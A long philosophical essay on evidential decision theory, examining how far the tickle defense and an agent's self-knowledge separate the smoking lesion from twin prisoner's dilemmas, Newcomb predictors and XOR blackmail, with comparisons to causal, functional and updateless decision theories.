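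A second effect of the upbringing can matter more. Suppose that kind people from generous homes cooperate 95% of the time and kind people from harsh homes only 70%, perhaps because harsh homes teach children to expect others to take advantage of them. Kind people still cooperate 90% of the time on average. But even if Alice is certain that she is kind, her cooperation is now evidence that the home was generous. The probability that Bob cooperates is 0.69 if she does and 0.44 if she doesn't, so knowing that she is kind reduces the difference only from 0.31 to 0.25. To remove the rest, she also needs to know how much she expects others to take advantage of her. That expectation is part of how she decides, so she would know it if she knew her own decision procedure.

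Chance influences are harder to deal with by introspection. In the original home, kind people cooperate 90% of the time. Suppose heat explains some of the exceptions. One day in ten is hot, and kind people cooperate 45% of the time on hot days and 95% of the time on other days. The weather doesn't affect people who aren't kind. If Alice knows she is kind but not whether today is hot, the probability that Bob cooperates is 0.66 if she cooperates and 0.49 if she defects. She may know that heat makes her irritable, and so understand her own procedure, without knowing that today is hot.

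In practice she would feel the heat, or at least the irritation, and either would serve as a tickle. She might not notice a subtler influence, like the flashed word in Sobel's cinema, or a slip that happens after she has decided, like those of van Fraassen's prisoners.

The game theorists Brandenburger and Friedenberg (2008) draw a related distinction in *Intrinsic correlation in games*. "Intrinsic" correlation comes from the players' own beliefs about the game, while "extrinsic" correlation comes from outside signals. An agent who introspects can expect to find the beliefs that move her, but she may not find the signal that way.

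### Reasoning that must reach the same result

Suppose Alice has dealt with all of this. She knows that she is kind, how she makes decisions and what the weather is, and Bob's chance of cooperating is 0.64 whatever she does. She then learns that Bob may think about problems like this one just as she does. She gives a probability of 0.3 that his reasoning must end as hers does, and otherwise leaves her estimate of him at 0.64. For simplicity, assume that her choice is no evidence about whether their reasoning is linked. Then:

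P(Bob cooperates | Alice cooperates) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 0.75

P(Bob cooperates | Alice defects) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45

Her self-knowledge doesn't remove this difference of 0.3. Let K stand for everything she knows about her values and her procedure. She hasn't finished thinking, and given K she is 90% confident that she will cooperate. In the linked case, Bob also has a 0.9 probability of cooperating, and the probability that both cooperate is 0.9 because both choices depend on the same unknown result. If K screened off her choice from Bob's, the probability that both cooperate would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

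Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, quotes a comparison by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who pointed out that schoolchildren don't choose what 507 divided by 13 is but figure it out. A girl who knows long division, and knows that her classmate is using it too, doesn't yet know what he will write down, but she learns it when she works out the answer herself and gets 39.

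For this reason Oesterheld calls the correlation between similar reasoners logical and distinguishes it from the medical cases, where a gene influences the decision. He says the reasoning behind cooperation involves no common cause of the decisions. That seems too strong, since two people who reason alike usually learned to from similar teachers, or have similar brains. But once Alice knows how she reasons, she learns nothing more about her teachers from her choice. She still doesn't know the result of that reasoning, and that result connects her choice with Bob's.

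The two kinds of correlation also look different in a statistical record. Self-knowledge would not change the original 0.62 and 0.38 in a survey of many pairs from such homes, just as it would not change the smokers' cancer rates. Oesterheld notes, however, that if two identical reasoners face the same problem repeatedly and always cooperate, the record shows no correlation, because neither choice ever varies. The correlation exists only in the credences of someone who doesn't yet know what the reasoners will do.

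Whether 0.3 is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose that cooperating means paying a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, and that Alice cares only about her own payoff. EDT scores cooperating at 0.75b − c and defecting at 0.45b, so she should cooperate if

0.3b > c

Her choice doesn't depend on her overall estimate of how likely Bob is to cooperate, only on the difference. If c is 1 and b is 4, cooperating scores 2.00 and defecting scores 1.80. If b is 3, cooperating scores 1.25 and defecting scores 1.35, so she should defect. Finnveden states the same rule for players who can each pay 1 dollar to send the other 3, where the difference has to exceed one third for cooperating to be better.

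| What Alice knows about her kindness | Chance that their reasoning is linked | Difference | EDT recommends cooperating if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.23 | b > 4.3c |
| She is kind | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.46 | b > 2.2c |
| She is kind | 0.3 | 0.30 | b > 3.3c |

Self-knowledge therefore makes Alice less willing to cooperate, but doesn't always stop her. If b is 3, learning that she is kind makes her switch from cooperating to defecting, because cooperating is no longer good news about her upbringing. If b is 4, she cooperates whether or not she knows that she is kind. Neal, who thinks that CDT gives the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma, would have her defect in every row. A further question is whether an evidentialist who gives up the rest of the correlation can keep the 0.3 on principle.

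### How much reasoning two people share

The 0.3 figure is only an illustration, and it is probably much too high for most pairs of people. Two people who both accept EDT need not reach the same answer, as DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”* in the context of bargaining between AI systems. He defines a decision procedure as the whole process that produces an agent's choice from her evidence. Two agents can take the same decision theory as their ideal and still model their problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts when the exact calculation is too hard. For example, Alice might treat the game as a puzzle about correlation while Bob treats it as a request for a favor.

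Alice's reason for cooperating also matters. According to Oesterheld, an agent who acts only because of some reason learns nothing about people who don't care about that reason or haven't heard of it. If Alice cooperates solely because her choice is evidence about Bob's, she learns nothing about a Bob who finds such arguments ridiculous. She also can't exploit the correlation by concluding that everyone except Alice should cooperate. Bob has no reason to make an exception for Alice, and if he reasons in a parallel way, he will conclude that everyone except Bob should cooperate.

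Evidence about the other players can remove even the correlation due to shared reasoning. Oesterheld adapts a game from Hofstadter in which 20 people who think alike each decide by post whether to cooperate. Cooperating gives each of the 19 others 2 dollars, and defecting gives oneself 5. Suppose each of the others is 30 percentage points more likely to cooperate given that a player cooperates than given that she defects. She then expects 5.7 more cooperators among the others if she cooperates, which is worth 11.40 dollars to her. This is more than the 5 dollars from defecting, so EDT recommends cooperating. But suppose that as she hands in her card, a postal worker who predicts the replies almost perfectly tells her that 18 of the others will defect. Her choice is now hardly any evidence about theirs, so she should defect and take the 5 dollars.

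She would have the same reason to defect if the postal worker had told her that everyone else was cooperating. If all 20 players hear predictions like this and defect, each gets 5 dollars, compared with 38 if they all cooperate. Weaker evidence has a smaller effect. Someone who has watched many similar people play already has a good idea of how such people decide, so she learns less from her own decision.

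Finding out *whether* two people's reasoning is linked is different from finding out what it concludes. Finnveden considers players who can buy evidence about the link for a small fee. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the difference is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1, which averages 0.3, and each can pay 1 dollar to send the other 3. Sending the money without this evidence has an expected value of 0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10 dollars. If both buy the evidence and send the money only if the difference is 0.5, each can expect to gain 0.5 × (0.5 × 3 − 1) = 0.25 dollars, minus the fee. An evidentialist who is unsure how alike the two players are therefore has reason to investigate.

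Such an investigation might not settle the matter, though. If Alice cooperates, she can test her credence about what Bob does when she cooperates, but not her credence about what he does when she defects. Two players could therefore agree about everything they observe and still disagree about how closely their choices are connected. Suppose Alice thinks Bob's reasoning is unlikely to follow hers, so she defects, while Bob thinks the connection is strong. Nothing that happens has to prove either of them wrong, and they could miss the chance to cooperate in every later game.

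### Kindness and reciprocity

A connection between two people's reasoning is easy to confuse with other reasons to cooperate. One thought experiment separates them. Two civilizations see each other through a wormhole and will never meet again. One person from each plays a prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates accepts a 1% chance of her own death, and one who defects imposes a 2% chance of death on the other. She might cooperate for any of three reasons:

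- Kindness: she cares whether the other player survives. Let K be the value she places on his survival, relative to her own.
- Correlation: they deliberate in similar ways, so her cooperating makes it more likely, by her credences, that he does too. Let C be that difference in probability.
- Reciprocity: her choice is evidence about what he *predicts* she will do, and he is more likely to cooperate if he predicts that she will. Let R be the resulting difference in the probability that he cooperates.

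To a first approximation the three add up, and an EDT agent should cooperate if

K + C + R > 0.5

The threshold is the ratio of the cost to the benefit, 1% to 2%. In Alice's game the ratio is c/b, which is one third when each player can pay 1 dollar to send the other 3. The shared reasoning gives her a C of 0.3, just below that threshold. She should still cooperate if she values a dollar for Bob as much as 4 cents for herself.

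Self-knowledge removes what Alice's kindness would have contributed to C, since cooperating no longer gives her evidence that she is kind and that Bob probably is too. It leaves K unchanged, because K belongs to her values and doesn't depend on evidence about Bob. She left K out of her earlier calculations by assuming that she cared only about her own payoff. If b is large enough compared with c, a kind person should cooperate even with someone whose choice is unconnected to hers, and CDT recommends this too.

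Reciprocity depends on how the other player makes his prediction. Suppose Bob's reasoning has nothing in common with Alice's, but he has known her for years. He knows that she is kind, so he predicts that she will cooperate, and he cooperates because of that prediction. He is right 90% of the time. If Alice knows what he is relying on, R is still zero, because he makes the same prediction when she ends up defecting. His accuracy shows how well he knows her character, while R measures only how much her credence about his prediction still depends on the part of her decision that she hasn't yet made.

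Some people think that R is often large in everyday life, because they are good at predicting which of their friends would cooperate and can ask them how they think about such situations. A skeptic can agree that these predictions are accurate but reply that most of the accuracy comes from past behavior and experience with similar people, which Alice can take into account before she chooses. For R to be large, Bob has to follow her reasoning to its conclusion or observe something that depends on that conclusion. He could do this by simulating her. Her choice would then be connected with his prediction in the same way as it is with the choice of someone who reasons as she does, and self-knowledge would not remove either connection.

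Correlation and reciprocity can be hard to tell apart. Alice might have inherited a kind disposition because her ancestors kept meeting people who were kind for much the same reasons, which makes the disposition something like a prediction that others will be kind. One way to classify the correlation is by the mechanism that produced it. If the disposition developed because people benefited from being kind to those who were likely to be kind in return, the correlation is a case of reciprocity. If it exists because two people decide by similar methods, the correlation is a case of similarity. Finnveden makes the same distinction and sets prediction aside, so similar reasoning is the only source of correlation in his examples. The tickle defense handles the inherited disposition easily under either description, because Alice can know that she has it before she decides whether to cooperate.

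## Whether the defense also rules out one-boxing and cooperating with a twin

Alice still has a reason to cooperate with Bob because she hasn't finished thinking. She knows her values and how she makes decisions, but not what she will conclude, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that Bob's reasoning must reach the same conclusion as hers. If she becomes certain that she will cooperate, she puts Bob's chance of cooperating at 0.75 and can't learn anything more about him from her own act. This self-knowledge removes the rest of the correlation, so she no longer has a reason to cooperate.

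This creates a dilemma for an evidentialist who wants to smoke and also to cooperate with a twin or take one box. If she knows everything that fixes her choice, including the result, she has no correlation left to reason from. If she knows less, she may keep her correlation with the twin, but she may also keep correlations that the defense was meant to remove. For example, if a lesion affects people's decision rules and she isn't sure which rule she follows, smoking is still evidence that she has the lesion. The evidentialist needs a reason to assume that she knows enough about herself to smoke, but not so much that her choice is no longer evidence about her twin's.

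### When the agent already knows what she will do

Complete self-knowledge could also leave EDT without an answer, because EDT has no conditional credence to use for an act that the agent is certain she won't perform. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has argued for EDT, acknowledged this problem in a follow-up post, *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), calling it an important argument for CDT that he had left out.

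Jessica Taylor, replying to him in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, gives the example of an agent that can take a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar bill in a deterministic world. The agent knows its own program, and its model of the world implies that it will take the 5. The value of taking the 10 is then undefined, and the agent's calculation could return any number. If the number is low, the agent takes the 5, and its model turns out to be accurate. CDT gives an answer in this case, though Taylor points out that it does so by considering a world in which the agent breaks a physical law.

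An ideal reasoner would always have this problem. In standard probability theory, an agent gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of what she knows. If she knows all her evidence and that she follows EDT, she should know what EDT recommends before she calculates it.

Taylor's repair relies on the fact that the agent's estimates for both bills become correct as soon as it gives taking the 10 any positive probability. She therefore defines the value of an act with zero probability as a limit, using a sequence of agents that give every act positive probability, with the unlikely acts becoming ever less likely. She proves that an EDT agent of this kind takes the 10 dollars. The limit guarantees that the value exists, but the agent is still judging an act by a very rare case, which may be a poor guide.

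With a twin, how the rare case comes about matters a great deal. Suppose Alice has a twin whose reasoning always ends as hers does, but each of them has a separate 1% chance of accidentally doing the opposite of what she concluded. If Alice defects, either her reasoning and her twin's both ended in defection, or Alice had an accident, which is no evidence about her twin. The table shows what happens as Alice becomes surer that her reasoning will end in cooperation.

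| Alice's credence that she will conclude in favor of defecting | P(twin cooperates) if Alice cooperates | P(twin cooperates) if Alice defects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

If each can pay 1 dollar to send the other 3, the difference has to exceed one third for EDT to recommend cooperating. It does when Alice's doubt is 10% or 1%, but not when it is 0.1%. She therefore can't be more than about 99.5% sure that she will decide to cooperate, because EDT would then recommend defecting. Skyrms's chooser similarly stopped just short of certainty. Alice can, however, consistently be certain that she will defect.

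Demski reached the same conclusion about an EDT agent that knows its own policy and occasionally tries an act at random. Such an agent won't cooperate with a copy that uses different random bits. It already knows the copy's policy, so it is uncertain only about the copy's random bits, and its own act is no evidence about those. It also takes both boxes unless the predictor can foresee its random bits, in which case its act is still evidence of the prediction and it takes one box. Demski describes this as a very strong version of the tickle defense, since EDT then departs from CDT only in extreme cases.

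Demski also proposed a rule for causal decision theorists. If learning about an event would change the probability an agent gives to its own act, the agent should treat that event as an effect of the act. A prediction made by foreseeing the random bits then counts as an effect, while the lesion doesn't, because an agent who knows its decision learns nothing about its act from the lesion. A commenter objected with the case of two distant, deterministic copies with the same information. Their acts are perfectly correlated, but they can't each be an effect of the other. Demski answered that he meant a logical kind of causation, in which an agent controls what its perfect copy does.

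Alice could avoid Demski's result by evaluating her possible conclusions instead of her acts, as the smoker did when impulses were the problem. Her twin cooperates with probability 0.99 if she concludes that she should cooperate, and with probability 0.01 if she concludes that she should defect. These probabilities are the same for any nonzero doubt, however small, and a limit like Taylor's would extend them to the case where she is certain. This would let her cooperate, but it applies EDT's rule to conclusions rather than acts. It also requires her to take seriously a conclusion she is almost sure she won't reach.

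### Predictors who rely on statistics

Eells and Jeffrey both thought taking two boxes was right, so they could accept that self-knowledge removes every correlation of this kind. Their position is consistent, but it requires more self-knowledge than the defense needs in the lesion case. A smoker only has to know her beliefs and desires, because the lesion works through them. Someone facing a predictor may also have to know what she will conclude from hers, because the predictor might have foreseen it.

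Eells argued in 1981 that rational choosers who know their beliefs and desires will consider their acts independent of the prediction. Neal answers that this is true only if everyone who faces the boxes is perfectly rational. They would then all make the same choice, and predicting it would take no skill. In his view, much of a predictor's success must come from identifying which decision method, good or bad, each person will use.

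His own condition for a genuine Newcomb problem is that nothing a participant knows should change her credence that the prediction is correct given her act. This rules out the help that Eells relied on. Ahmed has a similar requirement. Neal shows that a predictor could meet the condition without exotic technology, by sorting people into categories and recording how often people in each category take one box.

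In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a category where only 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. The predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger one. Its predictions are then 77% accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

| What the participant knows | P(million) if she takes one box | P(million) if she takes both | Value of one box | Value of both |
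|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not her category | 0.77 | 0.23 | 770,000 | 231,000 |
| She is in the larger category | 0.139 | 0.139 | 139,000 | 140,000 |
| She is in the smaller category | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |

If the categories depend on something like brain volume, she may well not know hers, and EDT recommends taking one box. Once she learns her category and how the predictor treats it, her choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both. The category plays the same role as the lesion, so an evidentialist who takes one box here is like a smoker who abstains because she can't feel her craving.

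Neal thinks she should take both boxes whether or not she knows her category. In a realistic case there could be countless links between her choice and the statistics, such as the books she has read or the people she has talked to. He argues that she would take both boxes if she knew exactly what the links were, so she should do the same when she doesn't know.

EDT also has an awkward implication about information. Suppose she can take a free test that reveals her category, and her decision whether to take it gives her no evidence about the result. She will take both boxes after the test, so she expects about 312,000 dollars if she takes it, compared with 770,000 if she stays ignorant and takes one box. EDT therefore implies that she should pay up to about 458,000 dollars to avoid learning her category. Under the tickle defense, the smoker should use everything she can find out about herself,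 but this chooser expects to do better by not finding out.

Neal raises a related objection using his case of a lesion that affects people's decision rules. EDT recommends that an agent pay for a scan and then smoke whatever it shows. With the earlier figures, having the scan and smoking scores −4 before the fee, while abstaining without it scores about −7.6. She would therefore pay up to 3.6 for a result that can't change what she does after the scan, which Neal considers clearly irrational. Ahmed, answering a version of the argument about Newcomb's problem, says that the agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information. Before it, she takes her act to be a sign of what is in the box, and afterwards she doesn't, so different acts can be rational at the two times. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why one kind of ignorance is worth keeping, and the smoker's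 defenders could have said the same about a smoker who abstains until she notices her craving.

Even a participant who knows her category may not know how people in it usually choose. Her own choice is some evidence about theirs, and so about the prediction. Neal thinks most prisoner's dilemmas are like this. He imagines two embezzlers, each of whom can take 1,000 dollars for herself or leave the other a million. If one of them has seen *n* similar people choose, and half of them cooperated, her own choice is like one more observation. The probability that the other cooperates is 1/(*n* + 1) higher if she cooperates than if she defects. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating if *n* is less than about 1,000. If each could instead pay 1 dollar to send the other 3, EDT would recommend cooperating only if *n* were less than 2.

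This connection is much weaker than the one between twins, and better statistics would remove it. Neal points out that if the embezzler knew the probability that each such person independently cooperates, she would learn nothing about her partner's choice from her own, whatever caused their decisions. He recommends defecting in any case.

### Inclinations and deliberation

Ahmed's solution to the dilemma depends on what the agent has in common with the predictor or the other prisoner. The tickle defense works if the common factor is something she can observe before she decides, but it may fail if the common factor is the way she gets from what she observes to a decision.

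He applied this to an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice in a small Newcomb problem from their answers to earlier questions. The program had supposedly been right about 92% of those who took one box and 83% of those who took both. No such program existed. Of the participants, 65% took one box. Ahmed suggested that they thought the program had detected their initial inclinations. In that case, he argued, they knew those inclinations themselves, and they should have taken both boxes according to EDT as well as CDT. Neal agrees that this would follow but sees little reason to think the participants believed the program had detected their inclinations.

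Ahmed treats the prisoner's dilemma differently. In a passage that Neal quotes, Ahmed supposes that Alice and Bob share "a chancy mechanism of deliberation". Alice could know her beliefs, desires and inclinations at every stage and still not know what she will choose. To screen off her choice from Bob's, she would need to know the outcome of her deliberation, and "she can only find out about that by deciding what to do".

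This argument has a problem if the mechanism is chancy. Suppose it leads Alice and Bob each to cooperate with probability 0.7, independently of each other, and Alice knows this probability. Bob then cooperates with probability 0.7 whatever Alice does, for the reason Neal gave about the embezzlers. The correlation survives only if Alice doesn't know the probability, or if the same chance event settles both choices. Alice could learn the probability by learning more about herself, just as she could learn of a craving, so an evidentialist who wants to keep the correlation on principle should rely on a shared event.

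Neal also notices that Ahmed dismisses the idea that a lesion could affect which decision rule people use, yet allows two prisoners to share a way of deliberating. If the prisoners' deliberation can have a common cause, so can the deliberation of people with the lesion. The evidentialist therefore needs a principle that also works when the lesion affects reasoning.

### Knowing a procedure without knowing its output

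The most promising principle separates an agent's decision procedure from its output. It relies on *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about something that already follows from what one knows. Someone who knows long division but hasn't yet divided 507 by 13 is uncertain of the answer in this way. They can find it by calculating, without observing anything.

Let R be a complete description of an agent's procedure and everything she feeds into it, including her beliefs and desires. Let O be the output, K the lesion and B her twin's choice. The lesion can affect what she concludes only by affecting R. So once she knows R, the output should tell her nothing more about the lesion:

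P(K | R, O) = P(K | R)

Her twin's choice depends on the same output, and knowing R doesn't yet tell her what it is:

P(B | R, O) ≠ P(B | R)

This gives the evidentialist one principle for both cases, which is to use everything she knows about her procedure and treat only its output as open. The principle also covers Neal's lesion, because a smoker who knows which decision rule she follows has that information in R.

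One objection is that the principle makes slow reasoning an advantage. An ideal reasoner would know O as soon as she knew R, so she would have no reason to cooperate, whereas a slower thinker would have one. But nobody can use the result of a deliberation before finishing it, and an agent's ignorance of O ends only when she decides. By contrast, she could end her ignorance of a craving before deciding, by paying attention.

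A more serious difficulty is that the equation for the lesion can fail even if she knows every step of her procedure. Suppose she knows that one person in five has the lesion, and that 80% of people with it have procedures that end in smoking, compared with 20% of people without it. She knows nothing more specific about people who reason exactly as she does. Although she already knew R, her probability of having the lesion rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when she finds out that her procedure ends in smoking.

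To prevent this, she has to know what the features of her procedure indicate. If the lesion makes people impatient with long arguments, for instance, she can check whether she is impatient, and her conclusion then gives her no further evidence about the lesion. The correlation would survive if something had selected people's procedures for their outputs without leaving any other sign. It is hard to see how a lesion could do that, though natural selection might, by favoring a gene because of the choices it leads to. A predictor who works out what she will conclude responds to the output directly, and the twin's choice comes from the same calculation as hers.

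### Building the distinction into the rule

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both EDT and CDT. FDT does not require the agent to introspect. She regards her choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. To evaluate each output, she supposes that the function gives it and revises her picture of everything that depends on it. The paper calls this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It holds between two calculators working out the same sum, although neither affects the other.

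If the agent supposes that her function returns a different choice, the choice of a twin who runs the same function changes too, and so does the prediction of anyone who has worked out what the function returns. The lesion stays the same because it doesn't depend on the function's output. FDT therefore recommends smoking, cooperating with the twin and taking one box from such a predictor. It doesn't require the smoker to notice a craving, which is an advantage over the tickle defense for anyone who doesn't know herself well.

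FDT has its own version of the problem of conditioning on the impossible. If Alice's function returns "cooperate", supposing that it returns "defect" means supposing something mathematically false. FDT needs an account of what else would then be true, and of how far the supposition extends to someone whose reasoning is only somewhat like hers. EDT handles partial similarity more easily, because Alice's credence of 0.3 already measures it.

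FDT and EDT also disagree about what to do with new information, so FDT is not just EDT with a better account of the lesion. Schwarz notes that FDT recommends taking one box even if both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent who can see the million takes both boxes, because her act is no longer evidence about whether it is there.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues instead that one should follow EDT on the assumption that facts outside one's influence determine one's act, and CDT otherwise. Someone with an exact, deterministic twin would then follow EDT. But if the whole world is deterministic, earlier facts determine the smoker's choice too, so she would also have to follow EDT and would still need the tickle defense. Kment's distinction therefore doesn't by itself separate the lesion case from the twin case.

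### Predictors who simulate the chooser

Neal's advice changes if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. He doubts that any other method could be right 99.99% of the time, since a stray memory or a broken pencil might change what someone decides. He also assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious, so a participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation.

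Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely, and wants the real participant to get the money in either case. If she is real, taking one box loses 1,000 dollars. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put the million in the box. CDT therefore values taking one box more highly, by

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500

EDT also recommends taking one box, so the rules agree. Taking one box still has the higher expected value even if she is certain what she will conclude and her act is no evidence about what her counterpart does. The dilemma about knowing one's output doesn't arise, because her reason for taking one box no longer depends on a correlation.

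Neal's argument depends on the assumption that a simulation could be conscious. If the participant is sure that a simulation would have no experiences, she knows that she is the real participant, and Neal would then take both boxes, as he would with a predictor who uses statistics. The argument also doesn't extend to Alice and her twin, because Alice knows which of the two she is and nothing she does causes her twin to cooperate.

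Neal uses another example to reject the idea that the real and simulated participants are a single person who must always choose alike. If the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.9998. The expected gain over always taking one box is only 8 cents, but it shows that participants can benefit from letting their choices differ. As with Demski's copies, the participants share a policy, and only the outcome of each one's chance device is uncertain.

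### Choosing a policy in advance

An updateless agent answers the dilemma by following the policy she would have chosen before she knew what she would do. If her twin follows the same policy, both do better by cooperating than by defecting. Learning the output of her procedure doesn't undermine this, because she doesn't use that information to choose again.

She can still smoke, provided that the lesion works only through desire. In the earlier example, where 26% of people have a craving, she can compare a policy of never smoking with one of smoking only if she has a craving. Her choice of policy is no evidence about the lesion, so her chance of cancer is 0.14 under both. Never smoking scores −14, and smoking only if she has a craving scores 0.26 × 10 − 14 = −11.4. She still benefits from the tickle when she evaluates her options from an earlier point, because her policy can depend on whether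 she feels it.

But she has to decide how much self-knowledge to set aside. If she also ignores what she knows about her decision rule, her policy may again be evidence about whether she has a lesion that affects decision rules. She needs to set aside the rule's output but keep what she knows about the rule, which is the same distinction the evidentialist was trying to make.

It is also unclear how an agent should evaluate a single act without updating on what she has observed. *Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant 2017) describes this problem for an updateless EDT agent that doesn't choose whole policies. The agent wants to condition on the fact that it does something *given* an observation, without assuming that it makes the observation. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she will get a letter demanding money, and a 10% chance that she will pay if she gets it. She might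 read "I pay if I get the letter" as "either I don't get the letter or I pay". Conditioning on this reduces the probability of the letter to 9%, while conditioning on the corresponding statement about refusing reduces it only to 47%. Paying therefore looks like better evidence that the letter won't come, merely because she is unlikely to pay.

An agent can avoid this mistake by choosing a whole policy at once. But she then needs credences about what would happen under each policy, including those she knows she won't follow, so the problem of conditioning on the impossible can arise again for policies.

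The largest drawback is that she sometimes has to act against her present interests. She may leave behind 1,000 dollars in a transparent box, although she can see that the million is already there. People who reject that choice could still agree that it would have been useful to be the kind of agent who makes it. Following an earlier policy also changes EDT, and that change would need its own defense even if the tickle defense were sound.

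### What the agent must know and must not know

An evidentialist can consistently smoke and cooperate with a twin if she knows the following, with enough confidence for the payoffs involved:

- her beliefs and desires, and the procedure by which she turns them into a choice
- what those features of herself indicate about the lesion, her upbringing or the predictor's categories
- any passing influence, such as the weather, that affects both her choice and the other agent's

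There are also two things she must not know yet:

- what her procedure will conclude
- what the other agent does or has predicted, or anything that nearly settles it

She must also think it likely enough that the other agent's choice or prediction depends on the result of the same reasoning. And she has to evaluate her possible conclusions, or at least be much less sure of her conclusion than she is that no private accident will change her act. Otherwise she defects, like Demski's agent. Once she reaches a conclusion, she must act on it without comparing the acts again, because the comparison would then favor defecting.

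Someone who meets these conditions takes one box if the predictor has worked out what she will conclude, but she may not if the predictor uses statistics. In that case, knowing her own procedure can take the place of knowing her category, and most of the correlation disappears. Some may remain, because the statistics may include people who reasoned as she does. With a million dollars against a thousand, EDT recommends taking one box even if her conclusion changes the probability of the million by only slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point. The principle therefore distinguishes the lesion case from the twin case more clearly than it distinguishes the two kinds of predictor.

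The hardest condition for a real person to meet is probably knowing her own procedure. Someone who is still wondering whether to follow EDT or CDT doesn't know which rule she will use, so her conclusion is evidence about her rule as well as about her twin. She could describe her procedure more generally, as weighing the arguments until one side convinces her, and treat the choice of a rule as part of its output. But a lesion might affect which arguments she finds convincing. She would then also have to know which arguments she finds convincing before she knew which side had convinced her.

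## Cases where self-knowledge does not change the verdict

The smoker can notice her craving before she acts because the lesion works through it. Some critics of EDT have looked for cases without any such state, where an agent could know everything about her desires and EDT would still recommend the act they object to. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to drop the smoking lesion altogether, since EDT can answer it with the tickle defense. They put forward a problem called XOR blackmail instead. ("XOR", short for "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two statements is true.)

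### XOR blackmail

A woman hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, and also predicts whether she would pay 1,000 dollars on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the house has termites, or she will pay. In the letter the predictor explains all this and asks for the money. (Yudkowsky, in LessWrong's *termite dilemma*, objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there.)

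Suppose that the predictor is never wrong, and that before any letter comes the woman gives termites a probability of 1%.

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| She is someone who would pay | Letter comes, she loses 1,000 | No letter, she loses 1,000,000 |
| She is someone who would refuse | No letter, she loses nothing | Letter comes, she loses 1,000,000 |

Once she has the letter, only two of the four cells remain possible. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites. Functional decision theory also recommends refusing, because the output of her decision function affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites.

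She may know exactly how much she values money, how much she dreads termites and which decision rule she follows. None of this is evidence about the state of her house. The graph shows why:

termites → letter ← prediction ← her reasoning → paying

The termites and the woman's reasoning have a common effect, the letter, whereas the act and the cancer in the lesion case have a common cause. Two unrelated facts can become correlated for someone who learns about an effect they share, as happened to the smoker who knew that she had slept badly. Before the letter comes, the woman could infer nothing about termites from learning that she would pay, but afterwards she could infer whether she has them. Since this correlation comes from learning about the letter, there is no common cause that a tickle could reveal.

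With these stakes, EDT recommends paying whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 51.3%. At 95% accuracy, her chance of termites is about 0.05% if she pays and 16% if she refuses.

But this accuracy has to hold given everything she knows about herself. Suppose the predictor relies on a personality questionnaire, and the woman knows that her answers marked her as someone who pays. She can then infer from the letter that she has no termites, whether or not she pays, so EDT recommends keeping the 1,000 dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the tickle defense doesn't help at all in this problem. That is true if the predictor can follow her reasoning to its end, but too strong if the predictor relies on traits she can know about.

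Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, recasts the problem as a smoking case in which an honest, all-knowing predictor tells a smoker that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't. On the earlier figures, half of the people with the lesion and 5% of the others get cancer, smoking is worth 10, and cancer is worth −100. EDT therefore scores smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at −5. Even if she is certain of her craving, EDT recommends abstaining, because the predictor's statement connects her act directly with the lesion.

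### Paying for reassuring news

The idea goes back to Benya Fallenstein's *Exploiting EDT* (2014). Fallenstein had long been uncomfortable with the smoking lesion as the main case against EDT, because an AI system would know its own utility function, which could serve as its tickle. So she and Nate Soares devised a case in which that knowledge makes no difference. An AI agent that invests in the stock market assigns a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher with access to its source code finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then e-mails the agent asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. EDT recommends paying. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) published the case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* as one to which Eells's defense does not apply.

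An agent in the habit of paying loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars on average, while one that refuses loses 0.6 million.

Demski pointed out in a comment that an EDT agent that knew of the scheme in advance would send the researcher's e-mails straight to its spam folder, because it doesn't want to end up having to buy good news. Fallenstein agreed, and compared it to a CDT agent about to face Newcomb's problem. Before the prediction, that agent would pay for a potion that made it too weak to lift more than one box.

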